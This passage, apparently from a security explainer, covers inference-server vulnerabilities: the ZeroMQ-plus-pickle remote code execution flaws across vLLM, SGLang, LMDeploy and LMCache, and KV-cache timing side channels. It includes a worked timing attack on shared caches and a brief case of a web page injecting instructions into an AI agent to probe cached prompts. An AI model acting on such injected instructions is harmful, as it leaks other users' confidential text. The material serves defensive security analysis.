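# Security by design for AI developers: how performance shortcuts become vulnerabilities, and whether secure coding training prevents them

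## What is a performance workaround, and what does security by design ask instead?

Security by design means that a software maker builds protection into a product's architecture and default settings, so that safety does not depend on later patches or on how carefully someone installs it. Secure coding training has a similar aim, but it works by teaching developers to avoid, find and fix security flaws in the code they write or review. Both matter to anyone who runs AI models, because researchers have found serious flaws in the software that runs them, and some of those flaws came from changes meant to make the models answer faster.

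Much of that software consists of inference servers, which are programs that load a trained model and answer requests to it. Well-known examples are vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. A request is easiest to follow in vLLM because it is open source and its maintainers document it in detail.

### The path of a request

A chat application sends a user's question to the server's front process, which handles web requests. Here the text crosses its first trust boundary, a point where data from a source that may be hostile reaches code that acts on it. The front process checks the request and splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number). An operator can require a key, but the key protects only some of the server's web addresses. According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, anyone who can reach the other addresses can run the model, pause it or even update its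 weights. If the request contains a link to a picture, the server also fetches the file, so a malicious link can make it send requests to machines inside the operator's network.

The front process hands the request to the engine core, a second process that keeps the queue. The two communicate through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. The receiving side must turn bytes back into program objects, a step called deserialization. Whether this link is a trust boundary depends on who can reach it. Hardly anyone can if both processes run on one machine and the connection stays inside it, but otherwise everyone on the network can.

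The engine core then runs a loop. In each step, as Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a scheduler picks requests, the model runs once, and the engine adds the new tokens to each answer. During "prefill", the model processes a new prompt's tokens and stores intermediate results (keys and values) in the KV cache. During "decode", it generates one token per pass, using the cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text. The engine keeps the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. Before computing a block, it checks whether an earlier request began with the same text and, if so, reuses the stored blocks. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM enables it by default. Because work done for one user can now serve another, a trust boundary runs through the cache even though no data enters from outside at that point.

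The graphics chip (GPU) has a similar boundary. To keep the chip busy, the engine joins many users' requests into one long sequence and uses position indices and masks to confine each request to its own tokens. Separation between customers then depends on calculating these correctly, and a wrong index could break that separation.

Large models need several GPUs and sometimes several machines. Each GPU has its own worker process, and other processes run alongside the workers. A typical four-GPU server runs six processes in total, and one eight-GPU arrangement in vLLM's *Architecture Overview* runs seventeen. The traffic between machines includes instructions and pieces of the KV cache. vLLM's maintainers describe all of it as "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Finally, the tokens stream back to the user, and anyone who sends a request can measure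 the time to first token, which is the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives.

The server crosses another boundary when it loads the model, before any request arrives. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, the machine learning library on which vLLM builds, warns that models are programs and that running an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code.

### Why speed and memory dominate

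Latency is how long one user waits, and throughput is how many tokens or requests the server handles per second. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A larger batch lets the server read the model's weights once for more users, but each step takes longer.

Work outside the GPU can hurt both. Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025) reports that a small model takes about 5 milliseconds of GPU time per step on an NVIDIA H100. If message handling adds one millisecond to each step and doesn't overlap with other work, a 500-token answer takes 3 seconds instead of 2.5. Delays like this help explain why "near-zero CPU overhead" was a goal for vLLM's redesigned engine.

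Memory is a harder limit. Take a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights fill about 810 GB, on 16 GPUs of 80 GB each. Together the GPUs hold 1,280 GB, which leaves 470 GB for the KV cache and everything else. The cache needs, for each token,

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (126 layers, 8 heads of size 128, 2 bytes per number), this comes to 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. If a company puts the same 10,000 tokens of instructions before every customer's question, one cached copy of those instructions takes 5.2 GB. That fits easily in memory, but separate copies for a hundred simultaneous customers would take 516 GB, which does not. Sharing one copy also means the model processes the instructions once instead of a hundred times.

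### Three kinds of workaround

A performance workaround is a shortcut that improves speed, throughput or memory use by removing, skipping or weakening a protection. Many optimisations don't weaken security. For example, vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it later, which saves time and leaves every protection in place.

The memory sum makes it tempting to reuse work across users. By default, any request to a vLLM server can reuse cached blocks from any other. The maintainers document this as a side channel, meaning that the system's behaviour (here its timing) leaks information that its output does not. Their remedy is an optional "cache salt", a secret value that limits reuse to requests carrying the same one. Separating users reduces throughput moderately. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) tested eight instances of a vLLM-based system at full load and found that limiting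 reuse to requests from the same account kept 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. On that figure, a service that needs 100 machines with full sharing would need about 106 with this limit.

A developer can also save time by skipping a check. When a request includes a picture, vLLM normally computes a fingerprint of the file to see whether it has processed that picture before. Fingerprinting large files is slow, so a client may supply its own label instead, which the server uses without checking it against the file. If two customers use the same label for different pictures, the later one gets an answer based on the earlier one's picture. This also requires a shared cache, so the categories overlap, but the missing protection is the fingerprint check.

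The remaining kind of workaround is moving data by the quickest available route. PyTorch's tools for spreading work over several machines send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. This allows remote code execution, meaning that anyone with access to that network can run commands with the privileges of the person running PyTorch.

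The best-known precedent comes from hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and runs ahead, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. A program may use a bounds check to test that a memory access stays inside its intended region, but the processor may perform a forbidden read before the check has finished. Although the processor discards the value, the read has already changed which data are in its fast cache memory, and an attacker can recover the value by timing later accesses. Chip designers had assumed that discarding the results was enough, whereas PyTorch's maintainers knowingly gave up a protection. Several of the repairs sacrificed some of the speed gained by running ahead.

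### Speed or convenience?

Developers drop protections to make code run faster, but also because the safe way is more work. Developers who want speed need a faster safe method, while those avoiding extra work need an easier one. Outsiders cannot observe motives, so the practical test for a performance workaround is whether speed is the stated reason in a code comment, documentation or a security advisory.

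PyTorch's policy clearly counts as a performance workaround, since the maintainers write that they left out authorization and encryption "for performance reasons". vLLM's picture labels count because their documented purpose is to avoid repeated fingerprinting. The shared prefix cache also counts because the maintainers describe the salt as a balance of privacy against performance.

Other cases look like performance workarounds but don't qualify. Oligo Security, a security company, found a flaw it calls ShadowMQ in several inference servers and traced it to what it describes as a convenience function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, vLLM's developers meant the interface for transferring KV cache between machines to run on a private network, but a PyTorch component listened on every network connection regardless of the address they gave it. They had inherited an unsafe default, and the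 advisory doesn't give speed as a reason. vLLM's documentation also doesn't give speed as a reason for the web addresses that its key leaves open.

The test is weak because it depends on what people wrote down, and a developer in a hurry may leave no comment. Developers can also easily cite "performance reasons" without evidence, and PyTorch's maintainers give no measurement of how much authorization would reduce performance. A pass therefore shows only that performance was the stated reason, while a missing comment doesn't settle whether it was a reason.

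### CVE and CVSS

Many of the advisories are listed in a public catalogue, which gives each known vulnerability a CVE number. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In CVSS version 3.1, if a flaw's effects stay within the vulnerable component's own authority, the base score is the sum of an exploitability score and an impact score, rounded up and capped at 10.

Two entries in OSV, an open vulnerability database, show how exploitability and impact add up to a score. *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) describes a deserialization flaw in PyTorch's distributed tools. It scores 3.9 for exploitability because an attacker can exploit it over any network, with no special conditions, no account and no action by a victim. It scores 5.9 for impact because confidentiality, integrity and availability are completely lost, which brings the total to 9.8. *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a flaw in vLLM's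 messaging between machines that has the same impact, but the attacker must be on an adjacent network and already hold some privileges. These requirements lower exploitability to 2.1 and the total to 8.0.

The history of these entries is a reason for caution about both systems. Several parties dispute the PyTorch entry because they consider the behaviour intended, as does PyTorch's policy. OSV lists version 2.5.0 as fixed, but Debian's *CVE-2024-48063*, the entry for the same flaw in that Linux distribution's tracker, still lists version 2.6.0 as vulnerable. Debian's security team nevertheless considers the flaw a non-issue. A similar entry, CVE-2024-5480, was rejected. A design decision that its makers openly document can therefore be rated a near-maximal vulnerability or no vulnerability at all, depending on who assesses it. The vLLM maintainers decided not to fix the flaw in their software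 because it affects only an older engine that is off by default, and they considered the repair too invasive.

A CVSS base score also leaves out how likely an attack is. It has no field for why the flaw exists, so one has to read the text to apply the speed test.

### What security by design asks for

The main official statement of security by design is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen or so other countries. They published it in April 2023 and expanded it that October. The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker has built it to give reasonable protection against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. This includes being "secure by default", which means resisting common attacks "out of the box without added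 charge". The agencies explicitly apply their principles to AI software and models, and they want makers to treat security as a prerequisite to features and speed to market.

The agencies' three principles are that makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent, and put senior executives in charge of the change. As part of transparency, the agencies ask for complete CVE records, but they warn against holding a high count against a product, since it can also come from healthy testing. The same caution applies to judging a training course by counting vulnerabilities.

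The counterpart for AI is the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023, which CISA lists on its *Secure by Design* page. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the work, with CISA and 21 other agencies and ministries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. According to the guidelines, developers should design for security as well as for functionality and performance. In January 2025 the British government followed them with a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI.

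In the United States, CISA and FBI officials later added a list of bad practices. One is starting new products for critical infrastructure in languages such as C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer, when safer alternatives are readily available. Two leaders of CISA's Secure by Design programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, by which time some 300 firms had signed its voluntary pledge, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The programme may also have lost standing. In October 2026, Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project.

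The most useful part of CISA's guide for performance workarounds is its criticism of hardening guides, which tell customers how to secure a product after installing it. The agencies argue that customers lack the time and expertise to follow these guides, and that relying on them "simply doesn't scale". They would prefer that makers ship products with safe settings and publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing each one. A maker could still offer a faster, less safe option, but the operator would have to choose it.

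By that standard, vLLM's security page is largely a hardening guide, with instructions to isolate the network, configure a firewall, put a filtering server in front and salt every request. But some of vLLM's defaults are safe. Loading model add-ons at runtime and plugins that add web addresses are both off until an operator enables them, and the server refuses media downloads over 256 MB. These protections slow the server little or not at all, whereas salting and encryption, which do slow it somewhat, are off by default. Speed doesn't explain every default, since vLLM doesn't require the key at every sensitive address even though doing so would hardly slow anything down. In fairness, vLLM is free software, many operators serve only themselves and have no strangers' requests to keep apart, and CISA concedes that smaller makers may struggle to do all it asks.

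## How did one messaging shortcut put the same flaw into many AI servers?

ShadowMQ, the flaw that Oligo Security found in several inference servers, comes from combining two ordinary pieces of software. ZeroMQ carries messages between a server's processes. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, turns those messages back into objects and can run code while doing so. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported this combination in at least ten projects that run AI models or speed them up.

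### Why the processes need fast messages

A server can run a large model on several GPUs by giving each one a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism), so no GPU can produce a token alone. Before each step, the engine must send every worker process a message listing the requests in the batch and their cache blocks. The GPUs sit idle until that message arrives, so a late message delays every answer in the batch.

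Worker processes can't read each other's variables, because the operating system gives each process its own memory. Two processes on one machine can set up a shared region of memory, but every object sent between machines has to travel as bytes, which the receiver deserializes. Disaggregated serving, in which some machines do the prefill and others the decode, adds to this traffic. The machines have to transfer the KV cache and signal to each other which parts of it they can free.

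A programmer opens a ZeroMQ socket (an endpoint for sending or receiving messages), and the library makes the connection, queues the messages and delivers each one whole. One process can publish the same message to many subscribers, send jobs to a worker, or answer requests from many clients. ZeroMQ treats messages as plain bytes and doesn't interpret them. It offers authentication and encryption, but the programmer has to turn them on.

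Python developers use ZeroMQ through the pyzmq library, which includes a convenience function called `recv_pyobj()`. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* explains that the function has two lines of code. One receives a message, and the other passes the bytes to `pickle.loads()`, which rebuilds a Python object. The function and its counterpart for sending let a developer pass almost any object between processes without deciding how to represent it.

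### Why reading a pickle can run code

A JSON message holds only values, such as numbers, text and lists. A pickle also holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it reads the pickle, according to a note on SGLang by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. An instruction can name a function to call and the arguments to pass to it. That function usually creates the object, but it doesn't have to. Orca Security, a cloud security company, points out that the sender can name any function available to Python, including those that run operating system commands.

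Inspecting the object doesn't protect the receiver, because Python has already followed the instructions by the time the object exists. Anyone who can reach the socket can make the server do whatever the server process has permission to do. On an inference server, that may include accessing the model's weights, users' prompts and the passwords for other systems.

The example below receives a short notice that some cached data can be deleted. `FreeCache` is a message type the developer defined with Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types.

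```python
# Unsafe
socket.bind("tcp://*:6000")               # listens on every network interface
msg = socket.recv_pyobj()                 # pickle can run code here
if isinstance(msg, FreeCache):            # this check comes too late
    free(msg.request_id)

# Safer
socket.bind("tcp://127.0.0.1:6000")       # this machine only
raw = socket.recv()                       # plain bytes
msg = FreeCache.model_validate_json(raw)  # values only, or an error
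free(msg.request_id)
```

The safer version listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), the address a machine uses for itself, so other machines can't connect. It also reads messages as JSON, so even someone who does connect can't run code through them. That person could still send a valid notice that deletes another user's cached data, and only authentication prevents that. A server that spans several machines can't use localhost for this traffic, so it needs a private network address and a way to authenticate senders.

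### From Llama Stack to SGLang

Oligo's researchers found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Its default inference code opened a second network port, beside the main web interface, to receive messages between its own processes, which it read with `recv_pyobj()`. Oligo reported this on 29 September, and Meta fixed it in version 0.0.41, released on 10 October. The developers replaced pickle with JSON, according to Meta's entry in the CVE catalogue, reproduced in GCVE (2024). Meta scored the flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk scored it 9.8.

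The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that `recv_pyobj()` is only for trusted senders, but told Oligo that Meta had "made an unsafe choice" by using it on an open socket. The pyzmq project then added a warning to its documentation and changed its examples to sign their messages. These changes help developers who read the documentation, but they don't fix code already written or copied.

vLLM's maintainers published three flaws of this kind in the spring of 2025. Two were in the link to Mooncake, a system for moving KV cache between machines. The first, which OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) scores at 9.0, became public on 19 March. Six weeks later came vLLM's *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), about a socket in the same link that listened on every network interface and used `recv_pyobj()` to read acknowledgements. An acknowledgement only has to confirm that something has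 arrived, so almost any format could have carried it.

The third, CVE-2025-30165, is the vLLM flaw scored 8.0 that was discussed earlier, and the one Oligo counts as part of ShadowMQ. When vLLM's older engine spreads a model over several machines, the secondary machines subscribe to the primary and unpickle whatever it publishes, so an attacker can't simply connect to a secondary machine. GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025) explains that the attacker must first take over the primary or redirect traffic on the local network, and can then run code on all the secondary machines.

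NVIDIA disclosed the TensorRT-LLM flaw at about the same time and fixed it in version 0.18.2. According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in GCVE (2025), an attacker needs local access to the server. Oligo describes the same flaw as remote code execution and cites a score of 9.3. The flaw is in sockets that carry messages between processes, according to a summary of NVIDIA's bulletin by the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025). Whether an attacker needs local access to a given installation probably depends on whether other machines can reach those sockets.

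Oligo found the same pattern in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". According to Oligo, SGLang copied the unsafe deserialization along with vLLM's architecture and optimisations. Oligo says that Max, a server that the company Modular repaired in June 2025, borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang, but Oligo doesn't show a comparable header for Max.

Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. If ten servers depend on one library, its maintainers can fix it once and the servers only have to update. If each server has its own copy of the code, each project must discover, announce and repair the flaw separately. Tools that check for vulnerable packages by name and version may also miss the copies. In this case, the other projects had no fix to copy from vLLM, because its maintainers had decided not to change the old engine.

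Oligo's account of ShadowMQ ends by promoting its own product, which watches for this kind of behaviour. Records from Meta, NVIDIA and vLLM confirm that the flaws exist, but not how widespread the danger is. Oligo reports thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, "some clearly belonging to production inference servers", but doesn't say how many of them were production servers. It found the sockets by the greeting that every ZeroMQ connection sends, which doesn't reveal whether the program behind it uses pickle. ZeroMQ also has many uses outside AI.

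### What each repair closes

Four of the projects chose four different repairs.

| Repair | Project | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with declared types | Llama Stack | Reading a message no longer runs code | Strangers can still send valid messages if they can connect |
| msgpack, a compact binary format | Modular Max | Reading a message no longer runs code, provided nothing leads back to pickle | The same, plus any custom decoder that the developers add |
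| Message authentication (HMAC) | TensorRT-LLM | The server rejects messages from senders without the key | Anyone with the key can still run code |
| A new default engine | vLLM | The new engine doesn't have this flaw | The old engine keeps it |

Using JSON or msgpack removes the dangerous step. JSON produces longer messages and handles large blocks of numbers badly, so developers of fast servers often prefer msgpack. Neither format checks who sent a message, so a server that obeys well-formed instructions from strangers still has a security problem, though a smaller one.

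With an HMAC, sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the key and the message. Before unpickling the message, the receiver must repeat the calculation and drop the message if the codes differ. An HMAC suits a project that can't easily stop sending complex Python objects, but any machine with the key can still send a malicious pickle, so an attacker who takes over one worker can take over the rest.

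The time needed to authenticate a message depends on its size. Suppose a processor authenticates 1 GB per second. A one-kilobyte instruction then takes about a microsecond, which is negligible beside a step of several milliseconds. The 5.2 GB of cached instructions from the earlier memory example would take about five seconds. Speed is therefore a reasonable objection to authenticating bulk cache transfers in this way, but not to authenticating the short instructions sent to workers.

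Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because a new engine became the default in version 0.8.0. The old engine kept the flaw, and the maintainers' advisory told anyone running it across several machines to stay on a secure network. The advisory's range of affected versions ends at 0.10.0, so between those versions, an operator who switched back to the old engine reintroduced the flaw.

NVIDIA's repair was limited in a different way, because it covered only one channel. In May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed an unsafe deserialization flaw in TensorRT-LLM's server for MPI, a messaging standard from supercomputing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw at 7.5 and lists versions before 1.2 as vulnerable. Corgea, another security company, links that year's flaws to repairs that include removing `pickle.loads()` from code that handles model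 weights.

### The flaw returns in 2026

SGLang had two more open sockets despite more than a year of public warnings for developers of inference servers. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca reported one in its image and video generation module and another in the part that sends processed images between machines. In both, the server listened on every network interface and passed whatever arrived directly to `pickle.loads()`. The generation module had a setting for the listening address, but the code ignored it. Both flaws scored 9.8, although a server that handles only text doesn't open either socket.

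SGLang's developers added the generation module in November 2025, six months after vLLM published its advisory, so that flaw can't have come from an old file inherited from vLLM. Orca also counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` and similar functions across SGLang, and noted that different teams maintained the two vulnerable parts.

A researcher at CERT/CC proposed a patch that made the server listen on localhost and try msgpack, a safe format, before pickle. If a message wasn't valid msgpack, the server would fall back to pickle so that older components kept working. Adding msgpack therefore wouldn't have blocked an attacker's pickle, which isn't valid msgpack and would have gone straight to the fallback. Orca considered the patch acceptable as a temporary measure, but only because of the change to localhost. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer Orca or CERT/CC during the disclosure,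 and Orca published its account with no patch available. CERT/CC later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix.

In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded the same combination in KTransformers, which runs large models on a mix of GPUs and ordinary processors. One of its modes opened a ZeroMQ socket on every network interface, without authentication, and unpickled what it received. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.3. A repair proposed on GitHub would listen on localhost by default, add an HMAC to every message, use a data-only format for the cache, and restrict the unpickler to a short list of object types. This list blocks arbitrary functions and lets the developers keep their existing objects, but it is safe only if every type on it is safe.

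INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes another SGLang flaw, reported in July. A socket in a backup subsystem for models whose "experts" (specialised parts) run on different GPUs read pickle data from the network without authentication. The flaw had a severity score of 9.1.

The August case was in LMDeploy, the InternLM project's toolkit for serving models. Its disaggregated mode exchanges notices about cached data that a machine can free. The code called `recv_pyobj()` before checking that the result was the right kind of notice, which is the same mistake as in the unsafe example above. The socket was unusual because it connected outward instead of waiting for connections. According to HOL Guard's *CVE-2026-76850*, it took the address from a web request, and by default anyone who could reach the server could make that request without a key.

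The developers switched to JSON and added code that checks each notice before using it. They released these changes in version 0.16.0 on 19 August, three weeks after the report. ZeroMQ's authentication would not have solved the problem, because the engine would have authenticated itself to whatever machine the request named. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections to the messaging port would also have failed.

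LightLLM, another inference server, had two pickle flaws in 2026. In February, CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) described one in its disaggregated mode, which rejected localhost as a listening address and so forced operators to expose the server to a network. The vulnerable connection used WebSocket, an ordinary web technology, instead of ZeroMQ. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a second deserialization flaw in LightLLM as critical. The LightLLM cases suggest that pickle is the main problem and ZeroMQ is a common way to reach it.

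### LMCache: a safe format and a safe default

LMCache is software that stores KV cache outside the inference engine so that servers can reuse more of it. PyTorch reports that adding it to vLLM raised throughput by up to 15 times in tests with long conversations and documents. LMCache can run inside the vLLM process or as a separate server. If it runs separately, the cache survives an engine crash, but the two processes need a way to exchange data.

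Chen and Lin (2026), in *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths*, describe three ways to transfer cached data between a worker and the cache server. On NVIDIA GPUs, the worker sends a small handle that lets the cache server read the GPU's memory directly. On other hardware, both processes can use a shared region of ordinary memory, which in the best case requires copying the data once. If that region is too small, the worker pickles the data and sends it through ZeroMQ. This last path works everywhere but copies the data four times. For 5.2 GB of cached instructions, it copies about 21 GB, compared with 5.2 GB for shared memory in the best case.

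The flaw that the software company JFrog disclosed on 7 October 2026, CVE-2026-105192, was in the messages to this separate server. LMCache's developers had chosen msgpack as the outer format, and msgpack can't run code by itself. But it allows extension types, which are labelled blocks of bytes that the application must supply its own code to decode. For one of these types, LMCache's decoder called `pickle.loads()`. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the server made this call while reading the message's arguments, before checking what type of message it was. A reviewer who saw msgpack at the socket could easily have concluded that the channel was safe.

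vuln.today's *Lmcache* names the decoder as part of a "device IPC wrapper". The name closely matches the object that Chen and Lin describe on the fast path, which packages the GPU handle with details such as the data's shape and number format. If that is the same component, the flaw wasn't in the slow path that pickles the whole cache. It was in the way the fast path encoded a small object with a handful of fields.

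By default, the server listened only on localhost, so an ordinary installation on one machine didn't expose the socket to the network. But sharing a cache between machines requires an address the other machines can reach, and the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. People who deploy such software often start from the example, so its settings become their defaults. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full privileges, so a successful attacker would have gained those privileges inside the container.

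The safe default also didn't extend to the whole product. vuln.today lists four more LMCache flaws from the same day, in versions up to 0.5.5. Two are in web interfaces for managing the cache, which listened on every network interface by default and required no login. A third is in an interface that accepted and ran scripts, so an attacker didn't need pickle.

LMCache 0.5.6 fixes CVE-2026-105192. No fixed version existed when JFrog disclosed the flaw, and the release candidates for 0.5.6 still contained it, so operators need the final release. OffSeq's *LMCache* (16 October 2026) gives the affected range as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6. OffSeq's analysis is machine-written, but the range comes from the project's security advisory on GitHub. The developers replaced pickle in these messages with a list of permitted msgpack types. They also changed the examples to listen on localhost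 and stopped running the containers as root. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to upgrade the workers and the cache server together.

Version 0.3.9 dates from October 2025, a year after Meta repaired Llama Stack. LMCache's releases therefore contained the vulnerable code for about twelve months while the danger of this combination was public knowledge.

### Speed, convenience and copying

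These sockets exist largely because developers wanted to serve more requests with the same hardware. They split models across GPUs, separated prefill from decode and moved the cache into its own process, and each change created a new channel between processes. If everything had run in one process on one machine, developers would have had far fewer places to make the mistake.

Speed is a poor explanation for the use of pickle. Many of the vulnerable messages were small, such as an acknowledgement, a notice to free some cache or a handle with a few details attached. In LMCache, the path that pickles the cache data is the slowest of the three. vLLM's newer engine, which its developers had redesigned for speed, doesn't have the ShadowMQ flaw. Neither Meta's record nor vLLM's advisory gives speed as the reason for choosing pickle, so these cases fail the test for a performance workaround. The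 missing authentication is a little harder to judge because authentication slows bulk transfers, but that can't justify leaving it off the short messages.

Convenience fits the evidence better. Orca calls pickle "the path of least resistance" because it handles arbitrary objects without any description of their structure. LMDeploy's developers fixed the flaw by switching to `recv_json()`, which is also in pyzmq, but they then had to turn the object into plain fields and check them on arrival. That is little work for one notice but considerable work for a project with more than 20 such calls, many of them passing complicated objects. Listening on every interface also saves effort, because the same code works on one machine or many, but it relies on the network being private.

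The flaw clearly spread from vLLM to SGLang through copied code, and Oligo says it reached Modular Max the same way. AITER, AMD's library of fast GPU operations, may be another case. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes a critical pickle flaw there, in a file that has the same name as vLLM's vulnerable file (`shm_broadcast.py`) and uses the same types of ZeroMQ socket. These similarities suggest copying but don't prove it. The published accounts show no sign of copying in Llama Stack, KTransformers, LMDeploy or LMCache, and SGLang's own developers added new instances of the flaw after the original warnings.

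Removing `recv_pyobj()` from pyzmq, the function Oligo blames for the chain of flaws, would not have prevented all of them. SGLang's 2026 flaws and those in KTransformers and LMCache involved direct calls to `pickle.loads()`. Copying spread some of the flaws, but several teams seem to have independently chosen pickle because it was easy. They needed a safe way to send structured objects that was as easy as using pickle. A faster message format would have done little for them, since msgpack was already available and LMCache was using it.

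## What can leak when a server reuses one user's work for another?

The messaging flaws let an attacker run commands on a server, but a shared KV cache can leak information even when nobody breaks in and every message has a safe format. A customer may be able to tell from the speed of a reply that someone else recently sent the same text. If the server looks up cached work carelessly, it can also use one customer's data to answer another.

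### Why a cached prompt gets a faster reply

In the models behind almost all chat services, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same whatever comes next. Prefix caching reuses them, so the server can skip that part of the prefill without changing the answer. The reply starts sooner because queueing and prefill make up most of the time to first token.

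Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much caching reduced the time to the first output token on an NVIDIA A100 running vLLM and a 7-billion-parameter model. When the server had already processed the first 2,119 tokens of a prompt, the first output token took 32.8 milliseconds with the cache and 149.6 without it. For 1,447 tokens, the times were 38.7 milliseconds with the cache and 104.1 without it.

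The match has to begin at the first token. vLLM identifies each 16-token block by a number computed from the block's contents and the previous block's number, so a change in one block changes its number and every number after it. Two prompts that first differ at token 1,990 share 124 blocks, but they would share none if they differed at token 5.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster chips. On a busy server, long waits in the queue hide the gap. With a model of half a billion parameters, there was almost no gap.

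### What one fast reply gives away

Suppose a company pastes a confidential draft contract of 2,119 tokens into an AI service. A rival who has obtained a copy sends the same text from another account to find out whether anyone is working on it. By Addagada's timings, the server needs about 33 milliseconds if the contract is in the cache and 150 if it isn't.

Suppose the network and the queue also add a delay averaging 40 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 30. These figures are invented but plausible. The rival then expects a reply after about 73 milliseconds for a hit (the text is in the cache) and 190 for a miss. If the rival treats any reply under 131 milliseconds as a hit, they will be right about 97% of the time, assuming the delays follow a normal distribution. Researchers often express this accuracy as an advantage over guessing, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty.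 Here it is 2 × 0.974 − 1, or about 0.95.

That measure assumes that hits and misses are equally likely. If there was only a 1% chance that someone had sent the contract in the last few minutes, a fast reply raises it to about 28%, because most fast replies would be misses that happened to come back quickly. The rival can't confirm the result by sending the contract again, since the first request puts it in the cache and makes every later reply fast. The timing also doesn't reveal who sent the text.

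### The audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured how long the first token took to arrive. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which no cache could contain. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

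The researchers found caching at eight services, seven of which shared cached work between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, they detected this sharing in an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared the cache only within an organisation, as both companies had documented.

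A test that finds no timing difference is weaker evidence than one that does, because caching can go undetected. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache, yet the researchers couldn't see any difference in the timings. The test pooled hundreds of timings, so a positive result doesn't mean that an attacker could confidently tell whether any single reply used the cache. For sorting individual replies into hits and misses, the average precision was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

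Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. Most large providers now share caches only within an account or a similar grouping. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI shares them within an organisation, Azure within a subscription and Amazon Bedrock within an account, while Anthropic has narrowed sharing from the organisation to the workspace. vLLM's maintainers added the optional cache salt after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, which covers this timing leak.

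Sun and Xiao argue that limiting reuse to a single account is still too broad. Resellers put many customers behind one account, and someone who steals a key can probe the owner's prompts as well as run up the bill. An AI agent sends requests that nobody reviews, so a malicious web page could instruct it to probe for other text sent under the same account.

Confirming a guess is much easier than reconstructing an unknown prompt. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two laboratory attacks that reconstructed prompts with success rates of 89 to 99%, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts on real services and failed, where they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. They note that one of the laboratory attacks ran without network delay and cleared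 the cache between measurements.

Addagada's timings show why the attack is so hard. Each additional matching block saves about 0.9 milliseconds, which is too little to notice when timings vary by 30 milliseconds. An attacker must also guess all 16 tokens of a block before seeing any effect, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ possible blocks.

Addagada replies that many business prompts follow a template. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are 100 million possibilities, and each request can test one. A template does limit the number of guesses, but the attacker must also be able to detect a correct one. If the account number comes last, the attacker has to notice a time saving of less than a millisecond. The saving is large if a long fixed passage follows the number, because a correct guess makes the whole passage match. Developers can reduce this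 risk by putting private details after the shared text, which also lets the server reuse more of the cache.

### What isolation costs

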